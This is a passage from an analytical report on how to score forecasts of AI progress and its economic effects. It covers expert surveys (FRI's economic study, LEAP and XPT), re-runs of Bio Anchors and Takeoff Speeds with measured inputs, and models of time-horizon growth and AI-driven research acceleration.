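In the last row, 0.15 is how far each forecaster's probability is from the average of 25 percent. A and B's disagreement about whether rapid progress will happen accounts for more than three times as much variance as their disagreement about its effects.

The results from real forecasts were very different. Respondents gave their 10th, 50th and 90th percentile estimates, both unconditionally and for rapid progress. Karger and colleagues fitted a curve to each set and worked out what each person must believe about the other two scenarios, dropping people whose answers could not be reconciled. For GDP growth in 2050, with economists and AI experts together, 69 percent of the variance comes from forecasters' own uncertainty within scenarios, 26 percent from disagreement about growth given a scenario, 4 percent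 from forecasters' uncertainty about which scenario will occur, and 0.3 percent from disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities. For labor force participation in 2050, disagreement about the outcome given a scenario accounts for 52 percent of the variance, more than the experts' own uncertainty.

This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who compared forecasts of AI and growth in 2025 and concluded that "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He argued that people who expect an economic transformation and people who expect very little economic change would mostly agree about the economics if they agreed about how capable AI will become.

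Part of the contradiction comes from how much growth the surveyed experts expect rapid progress to add. The variance from disagreement about probabilities is the variance of those probabilities multiplied by the square of the gap in growth between scenarios. In the example the gap was 5.36 points. For the real experts, the variance of 2050 growth is about 5.0, and the two parts that involve the choice of scenario make up 4.6 percent of that, or 0.23. If the average probability of rapid progress was near the economists' 14 percent, the gap is the square root of 0.23 / (0.14 × 0.86), about 1.4 points. People who think rapid progress adds only 1.4 points to growth can disagree widely about its probability without disagreeing much about GDP.

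The survey sample may also leave out people for whom the gap is that wide. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that it may not represent the most extreme views in the AI industry, and they capped growth at 10 percent when they pooled the forecasts, although some experts had forecast much higher growth.

The method can also count disagreement about capabilities as disagreement about economic effects, because it puts people who expect slow progress and people who expect moderate progress in the same combined scenario. This matters little for growth. The median expert forecasts growth of 2.4 percent in 2050 under slow progress and 3.0 percent under moderate progress. If half the experts were certain of slow progress and half of moderate progress, the resulting variance would be 0.3² = 0.09, less than 2 percent of the total.

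Different readings of the same scenario are harder to rule out. In a rapid scenario, one respondent may picture excellent software and clumsy robots, while another may picture progress far past the threshold. Karger and colleagues concede that this would weaken their argument against Cunningham. They think the effect is small because respondents who departed from the text mostly made the same assumptions, which were faster cognitive progress and slower robotics.

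Disagreement among experts does not measure their error. If every expert shared the same mistaken belief about how AI affects growth, the variance from disagreement about effects would be zero, but their response error could still be large.

### What the same scenarios yielded in LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute uses the same three scenarios in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the monthly survey that produced the Millennium Prize forecast. In February 2026 LEAP asked 231 experts, 55 superforecasters and 706 members of the public a shorter version of the economic questions. LEAP's median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance and slow progress 25 percent, compared with 10 and 40 percent for the median economist in the main study.

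The two groups' forecasts of the effects were much closer. Under rapid progress, LEAP's economists forecast growth of 3.0 percent a year to 2030, against 3.3 percent in the main study, and both groups expected participation of 55 percent in 2050. Both gave 2.5 percent as their unconditional forecast for growth to 2030, despite their different views of AI. Karger and colleagues say the difference in probabilities could come from the mix of people or from timing, since the main study had begun in October. The two sets of answers aren't fully independent, because the main study showed its respondents LEAP's average answers from the previous summer, including a 22.3 percent probability of rapid progress.

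Later LEAP surveys applied the scenarios to other outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth wave, from May and June, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth, from June and July. The table gives the median expert's forecasts.

| Outcome | Recent figure | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
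|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $21 billion (2025) | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Chance by 2100 of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | — | 2% | 10% |

Experts expected rapid AI progress to raise growth in advanced economies to 5 percent in 2050, from about 2 percent in the past two decades. For emerging and developing economies they expected close to 6 percent, which those countries nearly reached in the 2000s. Some argued that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off poorer countries' usual route out of poverty. Nearly everyone expected life satisfaction to stay flat.

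The scenarios specify only what AI can do at the end of 2030, so a forecast for 2050 or 2100 also depends on the expert's guess about decades of later investment, compute and regulation. Two experts who imagine the same 2030 may imagine very different later decades. Much of the error in the life expectancy forecasts could therefore be scenario error, even if the experts had the right scenario for 2030.

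The nearer forecasts have the opposite problem, because the outcome comes before the scenario it is conditioned on. LEAP's experts put cybercrime losses in 2026 at $25 billion if AI progress to 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. Criminals in 2026 cannot use the AI of 2030, so rapid progress by 2030 is only a sign that AI was already improving quickly in 2026. The main study's "2030" questions have the same flaw, since they cover growth up to the beginning of 2030 and participation at that date, while the scenarios describe the end of that year. The difference between the rapid and slow forecasts therefore partly reflects what forecasters expect to happen before the scenario date.

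### Is "slow" slow enough?

Soon after the institute published LEAP's first results, Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the scenarios omit the possibility that AI barely improves. Respondents must choose among three futures, and Bouchard considers even the slowest close to artificial general intelligence. Calling it "slow" may anchor people to expect more progress than they otherwise would. Bouchard later pointed to household robots, which the slow scenario includes by the end of 2030 but Metaculus forecasters didn't expect until mid-2032.

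Connacher Murphy, a co-author of the LEAP report, replied in a personal capacity that respondents choose the scenario that best matches the world, so someone who expects stagnation can choose "slow" and someone who expects more than the rapid scenario can choose "rapid". More scenarios would cover more possibilities but tire respondents and make their answers worse. Murphy added that other LEAP questions cover the extremes, and that some people had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

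The reply explains what an answer means, but the question's wording may still have influenced it. Bouchard argued that nobody can judge whether it did from a single version of a question. AI Impacts, a project that surveys AI researchers, once asked when AI could do all "tasks" and when it could do all "occupations", and the median dates were 69 years apart. Murphy doubted that the two words mean the same thing, but agreed that framing matters and said that LEAP was testing it.

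Since then, AI progress has made the lower limit of the scale matter less for research than for robots. In the slow scenario, genuine breakthroughs still come almost entirely from people, and OpenAI's AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 already goes beyond that. Scoring is still a problem because the survey has no scenario below "slow" or above "rapid". If progress had stopped in 2025, a panel would have had to choose "slow", and the institute would have scored forecasts that assumed AI could do half of all day-long software jobs. The response scores would then have included error from the mismatch between the scenario and what happened. The same would happen if AI went far past the rapid scenario.

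LEAP's first survey asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, and the institute reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. In a separate criticism, Bouchard pointed out that a predicted vote share is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55 percent of the vote may be 90 percent sure that the candidate will win. The institute corrected its report, which now says the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The main economic study avoids the problem by asking for the probability that more panelists will choose a given scenario than any other.

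### Scoring the forecasts in 2030

The question asks respondents to imagine a panel of AI experts, economists and policy specialists voting at the end of 2030 on which scenario best matches the world. The winning scenario will count as the realized one. The instructions tell respondents to allow for uncertainty both about AI and about how the experts will see it. Climate scientists also had to estimate their realized driver, but they could put a range around it. The vote produces a single winner, and a scenario could win with 40 percent of the vote. The panelists will also have to weigh achievements against each other, perhaps rapid progress in mathematics against slow progress in plumbing.

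Once the panel has chosen, the institute can void the forecasts for the other two scenarios and score the rest. Suppose the panel chooses the rapid scenario and growth from 2025 to 2030 turns out to be 2.5 percent a year, which matches the economists' unconditional median. Their forecast given rapid progress was 3.3, so the response error is −0.8 points and the scenario error is +0.8. If the panel instead chooses the slow scenario, for which they forecast 2.0, the same growth gives a response error of +0.5 and a scenario error of −0.5. In the first case the economists expected too much growth from rapid AI progress, and in the second they underestimated growth under slow progress.

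The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the study, anticipates learning whose predictions about AI's impact are most accurate. The conditional growth forecasts cannot be scored before the end of 2030, and the only result then will be one country's growth rate over five years. A recession in 2029 could make the most pessimistic response model look best. The forecasts for 2050 cannot be scored until twenty years later, and the cybercrime forecasts will be no quicker to score. The FBI should publish its figure for 2026 losses in 2027, but nobody will know which of the two forecasts to compare it with until the panel has met.

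### Questions about compute, data and effort

None of these scenarios specifies how much compute or money goes into AI. In another wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, LEAP asked about the building of very large data centers. But an older set of questions dealt directly with the effects of inputs. AI Impacts, which began surveying machine-learning researchers in 2016, asked them how much less progress there would have been over the previous decade if an input had been smaller. It asked separately about halving research effort, funding, work on training datasets and progress in algorithms. For hardware, it asked what would have happened if the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20.

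Each answer implies a simple model of how progress depends on an input. A researcher who says that half the effort would have meant 50 percent less progress thinks progress is proportional to effort, while one who says 20 percent thinks the field had more people than it could use well. The hardware question removes 0.6 of the decade's 1.3 orders of magnitude of decline in computing prices, so someone who thinks every order of magnitude brings equal progress should answer about 46 percent. The answers for the five inputs can add up to more than 100 percent because the inputs overlap. For example, funding pays for both researchers and chips.

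Like the policy questions behind reciprocal scoring, these questions ask people to imagine the result of changing one thing, so there is no outcome to score the answers against. They also don't define a unit for measuring "progress". The only way to test a researcher's answer would be to turn it into a forecast, for example of a benchmark score at each of several levels of compute, and wait to see which level occurs.

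## AI forecasting models re-run with the inputs that occurred

Two models of AI progress, Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors (2020) and Tom Davidson's Takeoff Speeds (2023), are written as equations and are old enough to be re-run with the inputs that occurred. Climate scientists evaluated old projections in a similar way, using the actual forcing.

### How the two models work

Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI, and then when a developer could afford that much. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ arithmetic operations. Nobody knew the figure for AGI, so Cotra chose several biological quantities as guesses, or "anchors", and took a weighted average.

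The largest anchor was all the computation that animal brains performed during evolution. A smaller one started from a single human brain. As the blogger Scott Alexander explains in *Biological Anchors*, a system that matched the brain would perform about 10¹⁶ operations a second. If each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) accounts for ten of those operations, the system has about 10¹⁵ parameters, and training it takes far more computation than running it. Cotra also varied the computation required according to how far ahead the system had to plan, from seconds to years.

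In the Bio Anchors response model, AGI arrives when the effective compute of the largest affordable training run reaches the required number of operations. Bio Anchors gave a median arrival date of 2053.

Davidson replaced the threshold with a gradual rise in the share of cognitive tasks that AI could do as effective compute increased. In his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, his best guess was that training AI that could readily do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute (four orders of magnitude more) as training AI that could do 20 percent of them, weighted by economic value. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, his summary of the work, describes how he interpolated between those two points to get the share at any level of effective compute.

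The slope allows for feedback. AI that can do a third of research tasks speeds up the search for better chips and algorithms. The resulting increase in effective compute lets AI do more of the research. In a growth model from economics, new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which slows this loop. Adding the feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

### Forecast and measured inputs

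By 2025, five years of data were available to check the inputs. John Crox re-ran Takeoff Speeds that year with Epoch AI's measurements, and Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, used his results to explain why both Takeoff Speeds and Bio Anchors had forecast AGI so late. The two comparisons use different numbers, so the table shows them side by side. All figures are multiples per year.

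| Input | Expected (Alexander) | Measured (Alexander) | Takeoff Speeds settings (Crox) | Measured (Crox) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | Close to the measured value | — | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Compute per dollar | Close to the measured value | — | Barely above 1 | 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Training-run length | Left out | Counted in training compute | Left out | Counted in training compute |
| Training compute | 2.8 (implied) | 3.6 | About 2 | 4 to 5 |
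| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 | 2.5 | 12 |

Differences in yearly growth compound quickly. By Alexander's figures, effective compute was forecast to grow about 600-fold over five years but grew about 140,000-fold.

The measured totals, 10.7 and 12, differ only because they use different Epoch AI estimates of growth in training compute. Both assume threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency, and with Epoch AI's latest estimate of fivefold growth in training compute, the total would be 15. The expected totals are harder to reconcile. Crox's 2.5 follows from the model's settings, in which world output grows 3 percent a year, the share spent on chips grows 19 percent, and the share of chips used for training grows 55 percent. Together these give 1.03 × 1.19 × 1.55 = 1.9. Better algorithms add a factor of about 1.2, and slow gains in hardware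 account for most of the rest.

The difference between 2.5 and Alexander's 3.6 may partly come from the periods they cover. Cotra expected spending to rise quickly to a $1 billion training run in 2025 and then double every two years, while the price of compute halved every two and a half. With her 30 percent a year for algorithms, the assumptions for after 2025 give growth of 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.3, or about 2.4 times a year. Alexander's 3.6 may also be a mistake, since he gives the same number for the measured growth of training compute.

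A rough calculation supports the lower figure. Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3 to AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude. Growth of 2.5-fold a year is 0.4 orders of magnitude, so covering that distance would take 30 years and end in 2050, close to Cotra's median. With 3.6-fold growth it would end in 2042, and with 10.7-fold growth in about 2032. This only approximates Cotra's model, in which growth rates changed over time and the requirement was a spread of values, but it shows how much the date depends on the growth rate.

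Alexander attributes most of the miss to algorithmic progress, which by his figures accounts for 77 percent of the gap in effective compute, measured in logarithms. By Crox's figures, the share is only a little over half, because Takeoff Speeds also projected much too little growth in training compute. Alexander's praise for the forecasts of spending and prices therefore fits Bio Anchors better than Takeoff Speeds.

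Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the input she had studied least. Her main source was a 2020 paper on image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six models from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best model of 2012, and found that the computation needed had fallen 44-fold. It had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold efficiency gain each year. Cotra lowered the annual gain to 1.3-fold, partly because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow, well-defined test but could not do so for AGI. But researchers had already found most of the easy gains on AlexNet's task, while many remained in frontier AI. About 30 percent of her error on this input came from the adjustment and 70 percent from the paper's estimate.

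### Takeoff Speeds with measured inputs

Crox made two changes to Takeoff Speeds, replacing the growth rates with Epoch AI's and entering an estimate of how much AI research the systems of late 2024 could already automate. The dates are for AI capable of automating the whole economy, whether or not firms have adopted it.

| Version of the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original settings | About 2040 |
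| Measured growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| New estimate of present automation only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

The first change is strictly a re-run, since it keeps Davidson's response model and uses the growth that occurred. The second alters the response model. Crox judged that systems such as OpenAI's o1 could automate between 1 and 10 percent of AI research tasks and chose 2.5 percent as the central value. He put those systems at about 10²⁷ effective operations and, keeping Davidson's slope, calculated that full automation needs about 2 × 10³² effective operations instead of 10³⁶. The evidence for the 2.5 percent is thin, consisting mostly of interviews with researchers and tests in which AI agents matched people given about four hours for a research-engineering task.

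The order of the two changes affects how much of the revision each explains. Changing the growth rates first moves the date by five or six years, but changing them after updating the estimate of present automation moves it by only three or four. Any figure for how many years of the error the inputs caused therefore holds only for one order.

Alexander reports that Crox's version gives AGI in 2030. Crox reached that date in a further step, by assuming that growth in compute would slow from fourfold to about 2.5-fold a year by the end of the decade and working out three scenarios in a spreadsheet that left out most of the model's feedback. The scenarios gave AGI in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in 2035, with a mean of 2030. The 2030 figure therefore combines measured inputs with forecast growth after 2025.

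Alexander notes that 2030 matches current opinion, and argues that correcting two parameters would have made a 2020 forecast look prescient. Matching current opinion does not test the response model. AGI has not arrived, so measured growth rates have tested only Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts of the inputs. If AGI came in 2045, the response model would be badly wrong even with perfect inputs, and its agreement with opinion in 2026 would only mean that opinion was wrong too. The model and current opinion are also not fully independent, because the people who hold that opinion have seen the same growth in compute and the same agents, and Crox's 2.5 percent is the kind of judgment they make.

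Some evidence supports Alexander. He credits Cotra with assuming that progress would stay smooth and measurable in effective compute, whereas the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expected some new paradigm to make such calculations irrelevant. So far the measurements have mostly followed smooth trends. The main exception Alexander finds is a bend in METR's time horizon in 2024, when inference-time scaling arrived. Neither model's inputs include the compute used for inference-time scaling, so a re-run can't correct for it.

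A re-run also cannot produce a driver score. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organization Apollo Research, objected in 2022 that Cotra had entered variables such as algorithmic efficiency as single values instead of distributions. A single value has no probability attached, so it can't be given a logarithmic score. Using single values also made the model too confident, since it gave less than a 10 percent chance to timelines as short as today's median.

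### An input measured from the outcome

Researchers can measure money, chips and training runs without testing the resulting AI, but they can observe algorithmic efficiency only through performance. They find an older and a newer model that do equally well on a test, and the gain in efficiency is the ratio of the computation used to train them. Estimates of the yearly gain depend on the test, with a factor of 1.7 for Hernandez and Brown's image task, about 3 for language models according to Epoch AI, and more than 10 in some estimates for mathematics and coding.

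The test becomes fully circular when an analyst infers algorithmic efficiency from the outcome that the model is supposed to predict. Suppose a response model adds 10 points to a benchmark score for every OOM of effective compute. Training compute grows by one OOM and the score rises by 25 points. The analyst concludes that algorithms must have supplied the other 1.5 OOMs, enters 2.5 OOMs as the realized value, and finds that the model predicts exactly 25 points. The same method would have produced an exact match if the score had risen by 12 points or by 60. The response error is zero by construction, and any surprise about AI's abilities is counted as a scenario error about algorithms.

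The usual method is less circular because it compares models at equal performance, so the step up to higher performance remains a real prediction. But it still attributes part of the unexpected outcome to the inputs. When Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson "got killed on algorithmic progress", he partly means that AI systems turned out more capable for their training compute than the two expected. That could count as either scenario error or response error.

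Researchers can also try to measure each technique's gains separately. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites work that found five common refinements, including a better tokenizer and a different way of encoding word order, together reduced compute by less than a factor of 1.5. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each word, may save a factor of three. Other innovations are harder to count as compute savings. The original design behind today's language models could in principle handle long documents, but this took so much memory that the chips sat almost idle. For tasks that need a long document, the gain from a technique that fixes this problem can't be expressed as a particular multiple of compute.

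The original model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, used METR's time horizon to set how much effective compute it would take to produce an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. Scoring that model on time horizon would mean testing it against the data used to set one of its parameters.

### Time horizon under a compute slowdown

One solution is a response model whose only input is physical compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built one in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* to estimate how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizon. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon at 50 percent reliability doubled about every seven months.

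They start from two assumptions. The first is that time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, which is training compute *C* times algorithmic efficiency *A*:

*Y* = *F*(*AC*).

Write *g* for a growth rate and *ε* for the percentage by which time horizon rises when training compute rises 1 percent and algorithms stay the same. Then

*g*_Y = *ε* (*g*_C + *g*_A).

The second assumption is that algorithms improve through experiments, which use experiment compute *E*, and that ideas get harder to find:

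d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ.

Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. If experiment compute grows steadily, that ratio settles down once its top and bottom grow equally fast, which happens when *g*_A = (λ/β) *g*_E. With compute growing as quickly as it has, this takes only months. If training and experiment compute also grow at the same rate *g*, the result is

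*g*_Y = *ε* (1 + λ/β) *g*.

Time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so *ε* must have been constant too. If it stays constant, time horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth halves time horizon growth. The response model therefore requires only a ratio of past growth rates and no longer includes algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues found that the trend lines for time horizon and compute had nearly the same slope for OpenAI, the company with the best data.

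They used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to check whether *ε* is constant. The models within each family differ in size but share their algorithms. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation in time horizon left after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, and 95 percent once they adjusted for how efficiently each developer had balanced model size against training data. They do not regard this as decisive because it rests on 30 data points from two families, they inferred many of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and the slope flattens a little at the top.

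For the forecast's compute path, Whitfill and colleagues took OpenAI's own projection of its spending up to 2030, as reported by *The Information*, and assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Compute then grows about as fast as before until roughly 2028 and slows after that. An AI that completes month-long software tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that completes them 80 percent of the time arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. Milestones that AI reaches before the slowdown are not delayed, so the delay grows with the length of the task and the reliability required.

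The delays are longer if the flattening is real. When Whitfill and colleagues let *ε* fall as compute grows, the delay for week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability rose from two years to seven. Accounting for human researchers changes the results less. With plausible values for OpenAI, halving the growth of compute while hiring continues at the same rate would cut the growth of time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50.

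### What would score the slowdown model

Whitfill and colleagues also published a web application that converts any path of compute into a path of time horizon, so a later re-run doesn't require old software. The re-run does require three kinds of observation.

The first is OpenAI's total research compute for each year, which covers training runs and experiments but not serving customers. Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed the past figures from OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates, with some guesswork about which chips the company used and how fully it used them. The second is METR's time horizon for OpenAI's models, measured the same way throughout. This may be harder to get, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to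 measure.

The third is a change in the growth of compute. While compute keeps growing at its old rate, the model and the simple trend give the same forecast and so get the same score. If the doubling time of OpenAI's research compute lengthened from 7 months to 14 and stayed there for two years, the trend would predict a 10.8-fold rise in time horizon and the slowdown model a 3.3-fold rise. An actual rise of about elevenfold would be a response error in the model, and a rise of about threefold would be the first real evidence for it. On OpenAI's projection, that test can't begin before about 2028.

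A speed-up would be as good a test as a slowdown, and one may already have happened. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time of time horizons during 2025 at about three and a half months, half the earlier figure. If time horizon and compute grow at nearly the same rate, OpenAI's research compute should have been growing about elevenfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year, which implies perhaps four- or fivefold growth in compute because chips are getting cheaper. The comparison is loose, since the spending figure is more recent and includes the compute that serves customers, and the fastest models did not all come from OpenAI. Still, it suggests that something besides research compute was raising time horizons. Inference-time scaling and AI's own contribution to research are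 obvious candidates.

### Acceleration at Anthropic

Whitfill and colleagues exclude the second candidate by assumption. In their equation only experiments improve algorithms, so AI systems working as researchers add nothing without more compute. They acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. By contrast, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced time horizon, expected compute limits to slow the trend somewhat, but also expected AI to substantially automate AI research once it could do tasks tens of hours long, which would speed the trend up.

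In November 2026 METR published the most direct evidence so far on AI's contribution to research. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved on an index of benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speedup, and tentatively estimates that AI's help accounts for about 80 percent of it.

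If that is right, it is hard to explain with the compute-only model. Whitfill and colleagues' more general equation counts training and experiment compute separately and weights experiment compute by λ/β, for which they cite an estimate of 0.95. If both had been growing threefold a year, and progress on Anthropic's index is proportional to progress in the logarithm of time horizon, then doubling the pace without faster growth in training compute would require experiment compute to grow three times as fast on a logarithmic scale, or about 27-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's total compute spending grows about fourfold a year.

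Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much credit for the acceleration. A company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them. Tadepalli uses AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling research labor alone speeds up progress 1.46-fold, and doubling experiment compute as well speeds it up twofold. Accounting for the extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. Tadepalli's analysis gives experiments more weight than METR's did, but it does not support the assumption that only experiments count, since labor has the larger exponent.

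The estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. If the true value were 1.1, there would be almost nothing to explain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Nobody outside Anthropic can enter its realized compute into any of these models, because the figures are too commercially sensitive to publish.

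Even a rough estimate can still help test Crox's version of Takeoff Speeds. In its central scenario, AI automates more than 20 percent of AI research tasks by the end of 2026, but the overall pace of progress barely increases before 2028. If the pace at Anthropic doubled by October 2026, mostly because of AI, that would mean the response model has the feedback starting too late. If the pace rose by a factor of only 1.1 or 1.4, the discrepancy would be small.

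Whitfill and colleagues make the slowdown model's forecast conditional on no software-only singularity occurring, so it is unclear whether acceleration of this kind counts as a miss. If time horizons keep doubling every few months while compute slows, a defender could say that the condition failed and the forecast is void. A critic could answer that AI that doubles the pace of research is still far from a singularity, so the condition held and the model was wrong. The dispute would be easy to settle if the condition included a threshold, such as an independent estimate that AI has at least tripled the pace of algorithmic progress at fixed compute.

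A model that includes automation avoids this argument because it makes a forecast in either case. One example is METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), which simulates the share of AI research that AI performs and gives each uncertain parameter a range. Most of its simulated paths reach 99 percent automation by the early or middle 2030s. It explicitly assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and that this rate then declines gradually to 1.25-fold by 2058. Anyone can later replace that path with the realized one. The 2.6-fold rate is closer to the growth of the world's stock of AI chips than to that of the largest training runs, so whoever re-runs the model will have to use the kind of compute METR had in mind.

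## Forecasts of drivers and of capabilities graded separately

Re-running a model only works if the forecaster wrote one down. Many more people have forecast a driver and a capability as separate questions in the same survey. Grading both answers doesn't show how the forecaster thought the two were connected, so the grades aren't enough to calculate a response error. They can still show whether both forecasts missed in the same direction, and sometimes whether the error in the driver forecast could have caused the error in the capability forecast.

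### Spending and efficiency in the 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity and shorter-term developments in technology. They debated in teams and made their last changes to their forecasts on October 31, a month before ChatGPT was released.

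Several of the questions concerned drivers of AI progress, including the future price of computing power, how much the compute for the most expensive AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050, and how far researchers would cut the computation needed to match AlexNet at image recognition, the task Cotra had used to estimate algorithmic progress. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, compared the answers on spending and efficiency with the inputs to Epoch AI's model. The table converts these answers into multiples per year. The last column gives Epoch AI's (2026) figure for growth in training costs since 2020 and its threefold estimate for algorithms.

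| Yearly growth | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI's inputs, mid-2023 | Epoch AI's later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | 1.06 to 1.11 | 1.06 to 1.20 | 1.34 to 1.91 | 3.5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.2 to 1.6 | 1.4 to 1.7 | 1.6 to 4.5 | 3 |

The tournament's ranges run from the typical forecaster's 5th percentile to the typical 95th, so they should have been wide. Actual spending was far above both groups' ranges, and also above Epoch AI's.

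The median superforecaster expected the largest training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 had already cost about $50 million in August 2022, two months before the tournament closed. Part of the forecasters' error was therefore underestimating what training runs already cost, which they could not have looked up because OpenAI had not announced GPT-4.

The longer forecasts did worse. Hadshar calculates in a companion post, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, that the superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending would double every 8.4 years. Starting from $35 million, that gives about $300 million in 2050. Poleg uses Epoch AI's database in *The price of the frontier* to show that by July 2026 the most expensive run had cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, or about $500 million. Spending seems to have passed the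 superforecasters' 2050 figure more than two decades early.

To explain their low forecasts, some teams wrote that training costs had settled at around $10 million. Others expected a shortage of text to keep models small, and one team predicted that GPT-4 would not be much larger than Chinchilla, which DeepMind had released that year. Several noted that technology companies were cutting costs, or that continuing the old trend would soon exceed the budgets of the largest firms. The experts had started with much higher forecasts and lowered them after discussion.

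The efficiency forecasts are harder to judge than the spending forecasts, which are better evidence of a wrong belief about a driver. The efficiency question counted only one image task, and its source was an OpenAI results page that nobody had updated since 2019. One team took the lack of submissions as a sign that researchers had lost interest in the task. A forecaster could therefore have been right to expect both little change on that page and rapid progress in language models.

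### The forecasts in Epoch AI's model

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model estimates when a developer will be able to afford the training run for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI assumes that an AI system could do scientific research if a judge could not tell its papers from a human expert's. It uses a scaling law to calculate the training compute at which a model's text becomes that hard to distinguish, then lowers this requirement because it guesses that human judges need about 53 times as much text as an ideal statistical judge would. In the model, transformative AI arrives when the product of spending, computation per dollar and algorithmic efficiency exceeds the lowered requirement.

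Hadshar put the tournament's forecasts of spending and efficiency into this model and changed nothing else. The last column of the table shows the forecasters' own answers when the institute asked them directly.

| Source of inputs | Median year | Model's probability by 2050 | Model's probability by 2070 | Forecasters' own answer for 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2036 | 70% | 76% | — |
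| Superforecasters | 2065 | 38% | 53% | 3.75% |
| Experts | 2052 | 49% | 65% | 16% |

Using the superforecasters' inputs in the same response model delayed transformative AI by 29 years. Spending growth had the largest effect, followed closely by algorithmic progress, while the starting level of spending hardly mattered. Repeating the exercise with Bio Anchors, this time also using the forecasts of computing prices, gave a median of about 2090, compared with Cotra's 2050. In October 2023 Epoch AI raised its own assumptions, with spending growing 2.5- to 3.5-fold a year, and its model has since given a median of 2029.

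But the superforecasters' spending forecasts explain only part of their doubts about transformative AI. Replacing Epoch AI's inputs with theirs lowers the probability of transformative AI by 2070 from 76 to 53 percent. Their own answer was 4 percent. Even with corrected spending forecasts, they would have had to accept a very different model of how AI capabilities respond to inputs before coming near Epoch AI's view.

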